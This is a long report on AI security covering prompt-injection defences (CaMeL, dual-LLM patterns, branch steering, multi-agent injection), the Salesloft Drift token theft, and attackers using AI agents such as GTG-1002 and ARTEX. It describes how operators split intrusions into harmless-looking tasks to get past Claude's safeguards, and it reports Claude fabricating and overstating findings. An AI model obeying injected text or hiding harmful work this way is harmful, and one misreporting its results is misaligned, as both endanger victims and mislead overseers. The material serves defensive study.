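| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted data | Cannot change the plan in response to what it finds; an attacker can still alter the content of a message |
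| Map-reduce | A separate, isolated model reads each document and returns a narrow answer, such as yes or no | Suits only tasks that split into independent pieces; a bad document can still get itself misfiled |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text; another reads the text but has no tools | The reading model can still produce a tampered draft |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance, which calls tools and isolated models | Same limits as plan-then-execute |
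| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Protects against instructions in the request, not in the retrieved data |

Their map-reduce example is an assistant that has to find the month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and also sends the email, an instruction hidden in any file could make it send something else. If a separate model reads each file, a malicious file can at worst be mistaken for an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by sending a fake invoice.

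The researchers examine ten applications, including an email and calendar assistant much like Copilot. Asking the user to confirm each message helps, but even a careful user could miss data encoded in invisible characters. Fixing the plan before the assistant reads any email limits it little, because the choice of actions seldom depends on what an email contains. But when the user replies to the attacker's own email, hidden text in it can still influence what the assistant searches for and writes. Splitting the work between two models leaves the same gap, because the one that drafts the reply has read the attacker's text. The case studies are design exercises, and the researchers did not measure how many tasks each pattern prevents the assistant from completing.

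### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, closes part of that gap by controlling the data as well as the plan. It appeared in the spring of 2025, and Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, includes a description of how it works. In a CaMeL version of the invoice agent, a request to draft a payment would go through four steps:

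1. A privileged model, which sees only the clerk's request, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program opens the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the supplier's bank account in the company's records and drafts the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a step involves reading the invoice, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
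3. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each use of a tool, a policy written in ordinary code checks the values and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

Small print in an invoice announcing new bank details can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model finished writing it before the system opened the invoice. If the program took the account number from the invoice, a policy could refuse the payment because the number came from the wrong source. The supplier's request for rivals' prices would also fail, because the label on those prices would not list that supplier as a reader.

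Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, and 35 goals that an attacker might pursue by planting text in the data. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks and completed a comparable number of tasks.

### What the 2026 tests found

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, were less impressed with CaMeL when they reran it on the 16 banking tasks. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which also tracks where data came from. Randori allows exceptions called endorsements, where the program states in advance that it will trust a particular piece of outside data. They ran each task three times per model, using two or three models for each system.

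| System | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 67–71% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |
| Randori | 65–75% | 2 of 1,296 |
| Randori, no endorsements | 54–63% | 0 of 864 |

With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only about half as many tasks as it did without them. Sixteen tasks is a small sample, and the margins of error overlap. But Garby and colleagues cite a similar fall on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where another group's system completed 15 of 21 tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on. CaMeL completed 7 with its policies on. The favourable early summaries of CaMeL therefore need qualifying, because the policies that make it safest also prevent it from completing many tasks.

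Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For example, CaMeL labels a value when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when the secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, although an observer can learn as much from either case. CaMeL also restarts failed programs outside its data tracking, so repeated failures can reveal a secret bit by bit. Randori's interpreter has a machine-checked proof that rules out this class of error.

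Both successful attacks on Randori targeted the same task, reading a file and making the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. No label can prevent this, because the user did ask the agent to follow the file's instructions. Without endorsements, Randori blocked the attack but could no longer do tasks of that kind. CaMeL's designers had found the same case in their tests and treated it as outside what the system was meant to prevent.

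CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to read a database and one to send messages. They asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but an instruction they had planted in the database caused it to email the summary to an outsider as well. Each agent followed its own rules, but the coordinator copied the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's words. Their remedy is to give agents separate channels for instructions and data, and to have the interpreter keep outside data out of the instruction channel.

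In tests with five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with it and never with the two channels. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without added defences, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks rather than immunity to stronger ones.

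On another benchmark, of professional tasks that several agents share, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered it by about three more points on average. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all these tests with no policies configured, because they were studying whether an attacker could change an agent's plan. Judging by the banking results, a company that also wanted to control where its data went would probably see more tasks fail.

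Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder still to protect this way, because the privileged model has to plan without access to the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had it write long programs with a branch for each thing that might appear. The programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of the steps were fallbacks that went unused in a given run. The system kept at most 57 per cent of the leading models' performance, counting a task as done if any of several attempts succeeded.

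It also remained vulnerable to an attack called branch steering, in which an attacker leads the agent down a path that the plan already contains. For instance, the agent could click a fake cookie notice where the plan expected a real one, and end up on a malicious site. Policies do little to prevent this because, unlike a command to send an email, a click at some point on the screen has no fixed meaning.

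### A proof, and its conditions

In November 2026 Dongol showed that a builder can rule out some leaks. The proof, which Dongol checked by computer, compares an agent with a hypothetical copy that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. A leak is anything the agent could reveal to an attacker that the copy could not. If a monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could use, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text, then prompt injection adds no leaks, however the attacker words the instructions.

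David C doubts anyone can give this kind of guarantee for the model, but this one doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks. It does require strict conditions. A trusted planner has to fix the plan before the agent reads any outside text, so the proof does not cover the many agents whose model chooses each action as it goes. It assumes that each injected instruction produces a single action and that the attacker cannot time the agent's messages. It covers leaks but not other damage, such as a deleted file. An agent that has to reply to an email would lose the ability to send after reading it. As Dongol notes, a monitor that blocked every action would also pass the test, so builders have to check separately that the agent still does its job.

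Asking a person for approval can restore some of what the agent loses, but its safety depends on what the approval covers. Dongol examined an agent that needs its user's permission to send each reply. If the permission covers the next message, whatever it contains, an injected instruction can use it first to send private data instead of the reply. If it covers only the exact text the user saw, the private data isn't sent, although an attacker who can time the messages may still learn a little. In the imaginary company, the finance manager's approval should therefore apply to one amount and one bank account, and the payment system should refuse anything else.

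## The theft of Salesloft Drift's access tokens

An AI assistant that resists every prompt injection still needs credentials to reach its users' data, and a thief who steals those credentials can reach the data without the assistant. In August 2025, attackers did this to companies that used Drift, an AI chatbot for websites that mainly serves sales teams. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, the online service where they keep customer records and support cases. The attackers stole the access tokens for these connections from Drift's maker, Salesloft, and used them to copy the companies' data.

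Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. The figure is not a count of confirmed thefts, though later accounts often drop the word "potentially". The login company Okta was targeted but lost nothing. When CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* appeared that September, nearly 40 companies, more than 20 of them security firms, had publicly disclosed that they were caught up in the attack.

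### From a code store to customers' records

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google's Threat Intelligence Group published the first detailed account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, and attributed the thefts to a group they call UNC6395. Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, to find out how the group had got the tokens, and posted the findings on its *Trust Center*. Most of the dates below come from these two sources.

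| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attackers use Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, and copy code from it |
| Not public | They enter Drift's cloud environment at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and take customers' tokens |
| 8–18 August | They use the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens |
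| 26 August | Google publishes its account |
| 28 August | Google warns that every token connected to Drift may be compromised |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 6 September | Salesloft publishes Mandiant's first findings |
| 12 September | The FBI issues an alert |
| 16 September | Drift comes back online |

Mandiant found that the attackers broke into Drift's own cloud environment and took its customers' access tokens. This contradicts Kovalsky, a director at the security company Netskope, who wrote in MeriTalk in 2026, "Nobody had to breach Drift itself". The attackers didn't need to tamper with the chatbot or break into Salesforce, and Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

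How the attackers moved from GitHub to AWS is less certain. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) argues that Salesloft kept the secrets for its Amazon account in GitHub, so anyone who controlled the GitHub account could enter the Amazon one. Mandiant's summary is consistent with this, as it reports that the attackers searched for secrets and copied some. The summary does not explain how they got into GitHub, an omission that CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* had already criticised.

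Salesloft also first told customers that only those who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. Google corrected this after finding that the attackers had read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts through a separate Drift connection. The software company Elastic, whose Salesforce data the attackers had not touched, found one exposed mailbox. Salesforce cut off all of Salesloft's products on 28 August and reconnected the main one on 7 September, according to Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025). Drift was still disconnected the following February.

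### How a delegated token works

Drift connected to Salesforce through OAuth, a standard that lets one online service act in another on a customer's behalf. If the company with the invoice agent also bought a sales chatbot, the connection would work like this:

1. An administrator logs in to Salesforce with a password and a code from a phone, and approves the chatbot's request for access. The approval has a scope, which might be contacts only or everything the administrator can see.
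2. Salesforce issues an access token to the chatbot's supplier, and usually a refresh token as well, which the supplier can exchange for new access tokens.
3. The chatbot sends the access token with each request. Salesforce checks that the token is valid and covers the request, but does not ask for a password or a code.
4. When the access token expires, the supplier's software sends the refresh token and receives a new access token. Nobody logs in again.

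Giving the supplier an access token is safer than giving it a password, because the supplier never learns the password and the company can cut off the chatbot without locking anyone else out. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), the internet's standard advice on the subject, forbids the older method in which users give their passwords to the program.

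The weakness is that the customer's login checks happen only in the first step, perhaps years before a theft. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) describes this weakness in attacks by another group, which telephoned employees and talked them into approving a malicious app. After that, second factors, password resets and login monitoring no longer helped, and the app's activity could look like that of a trusted product. The Drift thieves got the same advantage without fooling any of the customers' employees. According to SpecterOps, customers thought of Drift as an approved Salesforce app, but they had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud.

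The damage a stolen token can do depends first on its scope. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend limiting each token to the least privilege needed, down to particular records and actions, and having the receiving server check those limits on every request. Salesloft, Google and the customers don't give the scope of Drift's tokens in their accounts of the theft, but the token for the internet company Cloudflare let the thief read the text of its support cases.

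How long a token stays valid also matters. According to an older edition of Salesforce's *Manage OAuth Access Policies for a Connected App*, a refresh token stays valid by default until someone revokes it. The security company Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, for reasons unrelated to security, but its token still worked in August, when the thieves used it. Sam Curry, Zscaler's security chief, told CyberScoop that the company had planned to wait until the end of that month to retire the token, to be sure that nothing still depended on it.

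An ordinary access token works for anyone who holds it. Binding ties the token to the program that received it. The program uses a private cryptographic key to sign a proof with each request, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommended binding in January 2025, seven months before the thefts, but did not make it compulsory for access tokens. Binding can still fail if the supplier stores the private key next to the token and the thief copies both.

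### Cloudflare and Okta

Cloudflare used Drift on its website and Salesforce for customer support. Its published timeline (Cloudflare, 2025) shows that the intruder entered its Salesforce account with the stolen credential on 12 August and returned on 13, 14 and 16 August to study the data. On 17 August the intruder exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the export job. Cloudflare worked out what had happened from the remaining logs. By contrast, Salesforce told the tax software company Avalara that its logs could not recreate exactly what the intruder had seen, according to Avalara's *Updated information regarding a security update for Salesloft Drift*.

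The support cases contained customers' contact details and whatever customers had typed when asking for help. Cloudflare does not ask for passwords or keys in support cases, but some customers had pasted them in. It found 104 Cloudflare API tokens in the cases, credentials that programs use to control a customer's Cloudflare services, and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

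Larsen and colleagues saw the attackers search the stolen data for passwords and cloud keys, and judged that these credentials were their main target. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable the stolen credentials. Cory Michal of the security firm AppOmni points out in IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) that they stay valid until each customer replaces them. In January 2026, the food delivery company Grubhub was facing extortion demands that reportedly drew on data from the Drift thefts.

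Salesforce and Salesloft did not tell Cloudflare about the intrusion until 23 August, six days after the export. Cloudflare then disconnected every outside product from Salesforce and began replacing the secrets for those connections weekly. Weekly replacement alone might not have stopped this theft, which took five days.

Okta also used Drift with Salesforce, and attackers tried to get into its account with a stolen Drift token. The attempt failed because Okta accepted such requests only from approved network addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). David Bradbury, Okta's security chief, described to CyberScoop a "short burst of attempts" from outside the permitted range, probably by an automated script that did not keep trying.

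Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and Okta's blog post is partly an advertisement, because Okta sells login products, including ones that bind tokens. But Cloudflare's evidence supports Okta's explanation. The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account from two addresses that Salesloft lists as malicious, and Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes only from a published set of addresses. Okta's limit on addresses would have blocked both logins. Zscaler, which had no such limit, reached the same conclusion. According to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025), the company's controls worked again that autumn, when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another supplier with connections to Salesforce.

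Okta's rule about network addresses is compatible with zero trust, even though zero trust began as a rejection of trust based on location. On an old office network, the right address was enough to get in. At Okta, a request also needed a valid token, so the right address alone did not grant access. NIST's model also uses location as one signal among several. Okta's rule is that a token should work only "in a specific, known context".

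The attackers had been inside Drift's own cloud environment, and the rule might not have stopped requests sent from there, because the address might well have been correct. Okta would then have had to rely on its other controls. Neither company faced this case.

### One theft, five tokens

The imaginary company keeps 100,000 records in Salesforce: 60,000 support cases, 30,000 sales records and 10,000 contacts. Its chatbot needs only the contacts. A thief copies the chatbot's access token from the supplier and can export 25,000 records a minute, so exporting every record would take four minutes. The thief has no refresh token or other way to renew access. The table shows how many records the thief can take under different limits on the token.

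| Token | From the thief's computer, within the hour | From the thief's computer, three days later | From the supplier's servers, within the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, all records, any address | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| One hour, all records, any address | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Permanent, contacts only, any address | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Permanent, all records, one address | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
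| One hour, contacts only, one address | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

The address limit is the strongest protection unless the thief is working from the supplier's servers, in which case it is useless. The one-hour limit helps only if the thief is slow or comes back later. The thief who stole Cloudflare's data needed about three minutes for the export but came back over five days, so a strict one-hour token would have limited this access unless the thief could renew it. Limiting the scope is the only measure that reduces the loss in every column.

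A token's scope also determines how far the damage spreads beyond the database. If one support case in 500 contains a password or key that a customer pasted in, a thief with the all-records token also gets 120 credentials, while a thief with the contacts-only token gets none. Those credentials could open customers' systems that the chatbot has never touched.

### Who sets the limits

Okta had required such controls of its critical suppliers since late 2023, but few of Drift's customers seem to have used address limits. Okta describes the work as a significant effort that included routing its employees through a private network. Many online services don't offer the feature. Bradbury told CyberScoop that setting up the restrictions takes days or weeks of testing when it should take a few clicks. According to the older Salesforce manual, the default setting enforces address restrictions only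 if the customer has configured some.

Some suppliers ask customers to remove the limits. Conga, which sells an electronic signature tool, tells customers in its setup instructions to keep the tool's refresh token valid until revoked and to relax the address restrictions, since the tool's address changes. This is the reverse of secure by design, because the supplier avoids the work of keeping a fixed address by having each customer accept a weaker setting.

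Salesforce has since taken some of these choices away from suppliers. Salesforce's *Secure Your Connected Apps and External Client Apps* required partners with apps used by more than two customers to comply with new rules by 11 May 2026 or risk losing their connection. Each refresh token now works only once, and the supplier gets a new one with every renewal. A token expires if it goes unused for 30 days. Salesforce accepts renewal requests only from addresses the supplier has listed, up to a maximum of 256. Once a supplier has certified that these settings are in place, it can't switch them off.

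These defaults are better than those customers had in 2025, and unlike CISA's pledge, they bind suppliers. However, the address rule covers renewals, so a stolen access token may still work from another address until it expires. The 30-day clock restarts whenever anyone, including a thief, uses the token. The new rules also don't narrow what a token can read, and narrowing that made the most consistent difference in the example.

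A month after the deadline, attackers broke into Klue, which gathers market intelligence for sales teams. They used an old credential that Klue had created for an abandoned prototype, then put code on its servers that collected customers' tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026). The security firm Huntress lost business contacts and price quotes, and received an extortion email. Millward (2026), in *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations*, names Tanium, another security company, among the victims. It is unclear whether Klue's app met Salesforce's new rules. Either way, replacing tokens often would have been a weak defence, because code running on the supplier's servers can collect the new tokens as they arrive.

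### The AI's part

The attackers took the data by sending ordinary database queries with Drift's tokens. They did not trick Drift's AI model, and the model chose none of the actions that took the data. Although the FBI calls Drift an AI chatbot and Kovalsky uses the theft as an example of the risks of AI agents, the attackers could have done the same with tokens from a web form or calendar tool that had the same connection. The Klue and Gainsight thefts followed the same pattern without a chatbot.

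Testing Drift only as an AI product, by trying to make it say or reveal something improper, would not have uncovered this risk. Security questionnaires did not uncover it either. Salesloft had passed Zscaler's and, Curry supposed, hundreds of others. An ordinary rule for machine connections protected Okta, which applied it to all its critical suppliers, whether or not they used AI.

AI security still needs specialists. Okta's controls would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot made its requests from the right place with a valid identity. CaMeL would not have protected Drift's customers, because the thieves never went through the chatbot. An organisation needs both kinds of protection. If it treats AI security as a separate subject, the people who test models and the people who manage suppliers' credentials may each assume the other group has checked the connection.

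AI makes such connections more common, because an assistant becomes more useful with each system it can reach. Kovalsky uses the term "authority drift" for the growth of an agent's access beyond what the organisation first approved. The idea is sound, but the Drift theft doesn't demonstrate it, because no public account shows that the tokens' access had grown. He cites a survey of 275 US federal IT and security leaders, sponsored by his employer, in which only 24 per cent reported high or complete visibility into what AI systems do through their connections to other software.

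Attackers who run their own AI agents also use stolen credentials, which gives organisations another reason to find forgotten tokens. Standards bodies are working on separate identities for agents, which would make an agent's requests easier to trace and stop. But attackers could still steal an agent's credentials from a supplier, as they stole customers' tokens from Salesloft.

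## Attackers using AI agents, from GTG-1002 to ARTEX

The attackers who stole Drift's tokens in August 2025 sent ordinary database queries. A month later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found a group that had used an AI agent to do most of the work of breaking into organisations. Over the next year security companies and government agencies tracked others doing the same and published their findings as threat intelligence, which is collected and analysed evidence about attackers, their methods and their targets.

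### GTG-1002

According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002 used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into "a handful" of them. The company detected the activity in mid-September 2025, spent ten days mapping it, banned the accounts as it found them and notified victims and the authorities.

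A person chose each target. The group's software then split the campaign into small technical jobs, such as listing the services on a network or checking whether a stolen password worked, and gave them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic eventually noticed because the activity went on for so long. A safeguard that judged each request alone had trouble detecting the campaign, just as an access check can miss a personnel officer who opens too many employee records one at a time.

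Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and preparing to use it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked through a victim's database for two to six hours, and the person needed five to twenty minutes. People also decided when to use stolen credentials to go deeper into a network. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the activity, so it measures effort and not the importance of human decisions such as approving an attack.

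Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic's account gave other defenders little to work with. It names no victims, includes none of the network addresses or file samples that companies normally look for in their own logs, and does not explain why Anthropic blamed the Chinese state. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without evidence that others could verify. Anthropic's public summary first gave the speed as thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic corrected the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

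Anthropic said it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations, but outsiders can't check what it shared. Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models, accepts Anthropic's account in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, but it relied on Anthropic's report, so its agreement adds no new evidence. Findings from other companies in 2026 make it more plausible that agents can work this way, but they don't confirm the details of this case.

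### Google's tracker, from November to November

Google published five editions of its *AI Threat Tracker* between November 2025 and November 2026. The first, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), came out a week before Anthropic's report and described attackers using malware that draws on AI to change its behaviour while it runs. The February edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reported more modest findings. Attackers were mostly using AI to research targets, deceive people and develop malware faster.

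In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers moving to "industrial-scale" use of AI. It had also found a zero-day exploit, a working attack on a flaw that has no fix yet, and believed that attackers had developed it with AI. Google said in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that the attackers planned to use the exploit widely and that finding it early may have stopped them. Techzine reported that the flaw let intruders skip the second login check in a popular administration tool, but only if they already had a valid login.

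By September, attackers were giving agents several connected tasks at once. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* describes a case Mandiant investigated that spring. After getting into an organisation's cloud systems, an attacker used an AI coding chatbot and some written instructions to plan, build and run a credential-collecting campaign in less than six hours. The campaign took thousands of third-party credentials. The agents managed the scanning and fixed their own problems. The traffic came from reputable network addresses because it originated in the victim's own cloud. Even so, Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous pipeline used against real targets.

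On 16 November Google reported that attackers had automated both finding and exploiting flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports that the evidence came from a server the attackers had left exposed. Their software compared popular web applications before and after a security fix to look for the flaw, then drafted an attack and ran it. It was labelled a pilot in its configuration. The server also held data stolen from victims, apparently with a focus on French media, entertainment and education websites.

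This goes beyond the September finding, but it covers only part of an intrusion. Google still expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks to be three to six months away, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Other companies reported different degrees of autonomy. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a nearly autonomous attack, confirmed by Taiwan's government in July, in which agents broke into 85 accounts without a person testing each one. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an attacker whose AI agent searched for targets and started attacks unaided, but the damage Unit 42 could confirm came from the attacker's manual work.

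Google also counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, compared with an average of 8 a month in 2025. Disclosures of flaws and exploits nearly doubled between January and August. These numbers are consistent with AI speeding up the discovery of flaws, but they don't prove it, because a single month may be unusual and defenders also use AI to look for flaws. Much of what AI produces doesn't work. After the developers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did nothing appeared online, and security staff had to check them all.

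Google's analysts say the current tools "trade stealth for velocity". They send a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code, which makes them easier to detect. Google expects them to become stealthier.

Some attackers targeted organisations' own AI tools. In 2026 Mandiant handled several cases in which intruders ran up charges on a victim's AI accounts. The charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases and totalled $1 million in the worst. A suspected North Korean group that broke into cryptocurrency companies altered the settings of an AI coding assistant so that starting it would also download malware. The group also named the access tokens it created after Microsoft Copilot to make them look routine. A company that uses agents therefore has to protect their settings as it protects its program code, and it can't rely on a token's name to identify its owner.

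### ARTEX

ARTEX is a free program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it in July 2026. The operator names a target and a goal in plain language, and ARTEX breaks the goal into tasks, assigns them to several AI agents and revises its plan based on the results. It has no model of its own but can use most of the well-known ones.

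Criminals and spies began using ARTEX within weeks. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. Some had gone from choosing a target to holding privileged, administrator-level access in less than three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people from financial institutions. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that the program works best against systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and staff tools.

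The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, but copies and a commercial version are still circulating. Attackers' choice of models also leaves Western AI companies with little control. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' systems that the FBI analysed, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones, which showed no visible safeguards when the operator described the work as penetration testing. Anthropic could ban GTG-1002's accounts because the group was using Anthropic's service, but nobody can cut off someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

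According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the security company CrowdStrike had earlier reported that a Chinese group used ARTEX agents to break into about 140 targets in 11 days. GTG-1002 had broken into only a handful of its roughly 30 targets. The companies that reported the two campaigns may count break-ins differently, but the gap is large.

### The ConnectWise compromise

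The best-documented use of ARTEX began with a supplier, ConnectWise, which sells software to firms that run other companies' IT. Its Cloud Backup service had standing permission to sign in to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, which Microsoft calls tenants. On 21 October, Microsoft blamed the compromise of the service on Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state.

IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* distinguishes two campaigns that Microsoft described. In one, between 10 and 14 October, the group's systems tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. All of the more than 151,000 attempts failed, and account lockouts stopped almost 98 per cent of them. In the other, the group used stolen credentials belonging to ConnectWise's applications, which could sign in without a password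 or phone code. The agents signed in more than 200 times in under four minutes with four credentials, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. How the group got the credentials is still unclear.

In some tenants, the attackers changed identities and privileged roles. The security company Huntress saw an application in one tenant give itself the top administrator role. The attackers also added credentials that would last until 2028.

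The most quoted figure from this attack, 2,250 tenants, has changed meaning as people repeated it. Microsoft wrote that Storm-0940 used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants". The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* points out that CyberScoop reported Microsoft as saying the group used it "to reach" them. Press summaries of the FBI's alert said the compromise gave the attackers access to all 2,250. Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants by 16 October. A day later it had seen sign-in activity at almost 1,000, with more than 300 successes. Microsoft cautions that a successful sign-in doesn't mean anyone took data.

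Microsoft also gives a speed of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute for the 2,250 tenants, but its detailed account gives that figure as the peak rate of the password guessing, which failed. The agents may have been less important than the headlines suggest. Huntress noticed that the attackers went through the tenants in sorted order, a few seconds apart, like "a script working from a target list", which an ordinary program could have done. As in the Drift theft, the attackers got in with the supplier's credentials, and automation let them use those credentials at hundreds of customers before anyone reacted.

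### The UK's simulated company

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated networks, where it can control conditions that vary in real attacks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a simulated network called The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The network was small and poorly defended.

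On 1 December the institute published results from a much harder one, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate systems for the office, network management and research. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software watches for malicious activity. SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC helped review the design. Nobody deliberately added a way in. The models started without a login, and their one goal was to gain administrator control of the research systems.

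Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the Zero Energy simulation in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it.

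A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the external machines. This weakens the test as evidence that a model can get in from the internet, but matters less for its findings about internal defences, because zero trust assumes an intruder is already inside and the models still had no credentials.

The lack of active defenders matters more, because the security software ran automatically but no person or AI system read its alerts, cut off a machine or reset a password. OpenAI's models also ran with their safeguards off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits: the institute had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and the network had none of the cloud services, real users or old equipment found in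 most companies.

In September, Irregular tested how well GPT-6 Astra avoids detection and found it almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol, with success rates of 52 and 51 per cent. Astra was much better at finding and exploiting flaws, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* records no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two Astra models therefore probably do better against a company that doesn't monitor its systems than against one with an alert security team, which would have had most of a day to notice the median run. The institute's test had no such team, so it doesn't show whether this is true.

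Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, since many are less secure than Zero Energy. The safeguards on commercial models may not hold attackers back for long. AISI estimates that models anyone can download lag four to six months behind the best, down from six to ten months in 2025, so Haigh expects them to have comparable abilities during 2027.

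### What each source can see

Most threat intelligence comes from what companies can observe through their business. Anthropic has the attackers' exchanges with Claude, so it could time the human and machine work in detail, but it can't see what the same people did with other models. Google combines Mandiant's investigations, its tracking of attackers and data on how people use its Gemini models. Microsoft sees sign-ins to its cloud, including failed ones that a victim might never report.

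Amazon's decoy systems recorded AI agents between 3 October and 5 November, in campaigns to steal access to AI models and use it to run more searches. Amazon had only moderate confidence that ARTEX was involved, and could not verify the agents' reports of success elsewhere, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks*. Claude reported false successes to GTG-1002, so an agent's own log is weak evidence of a break-in.

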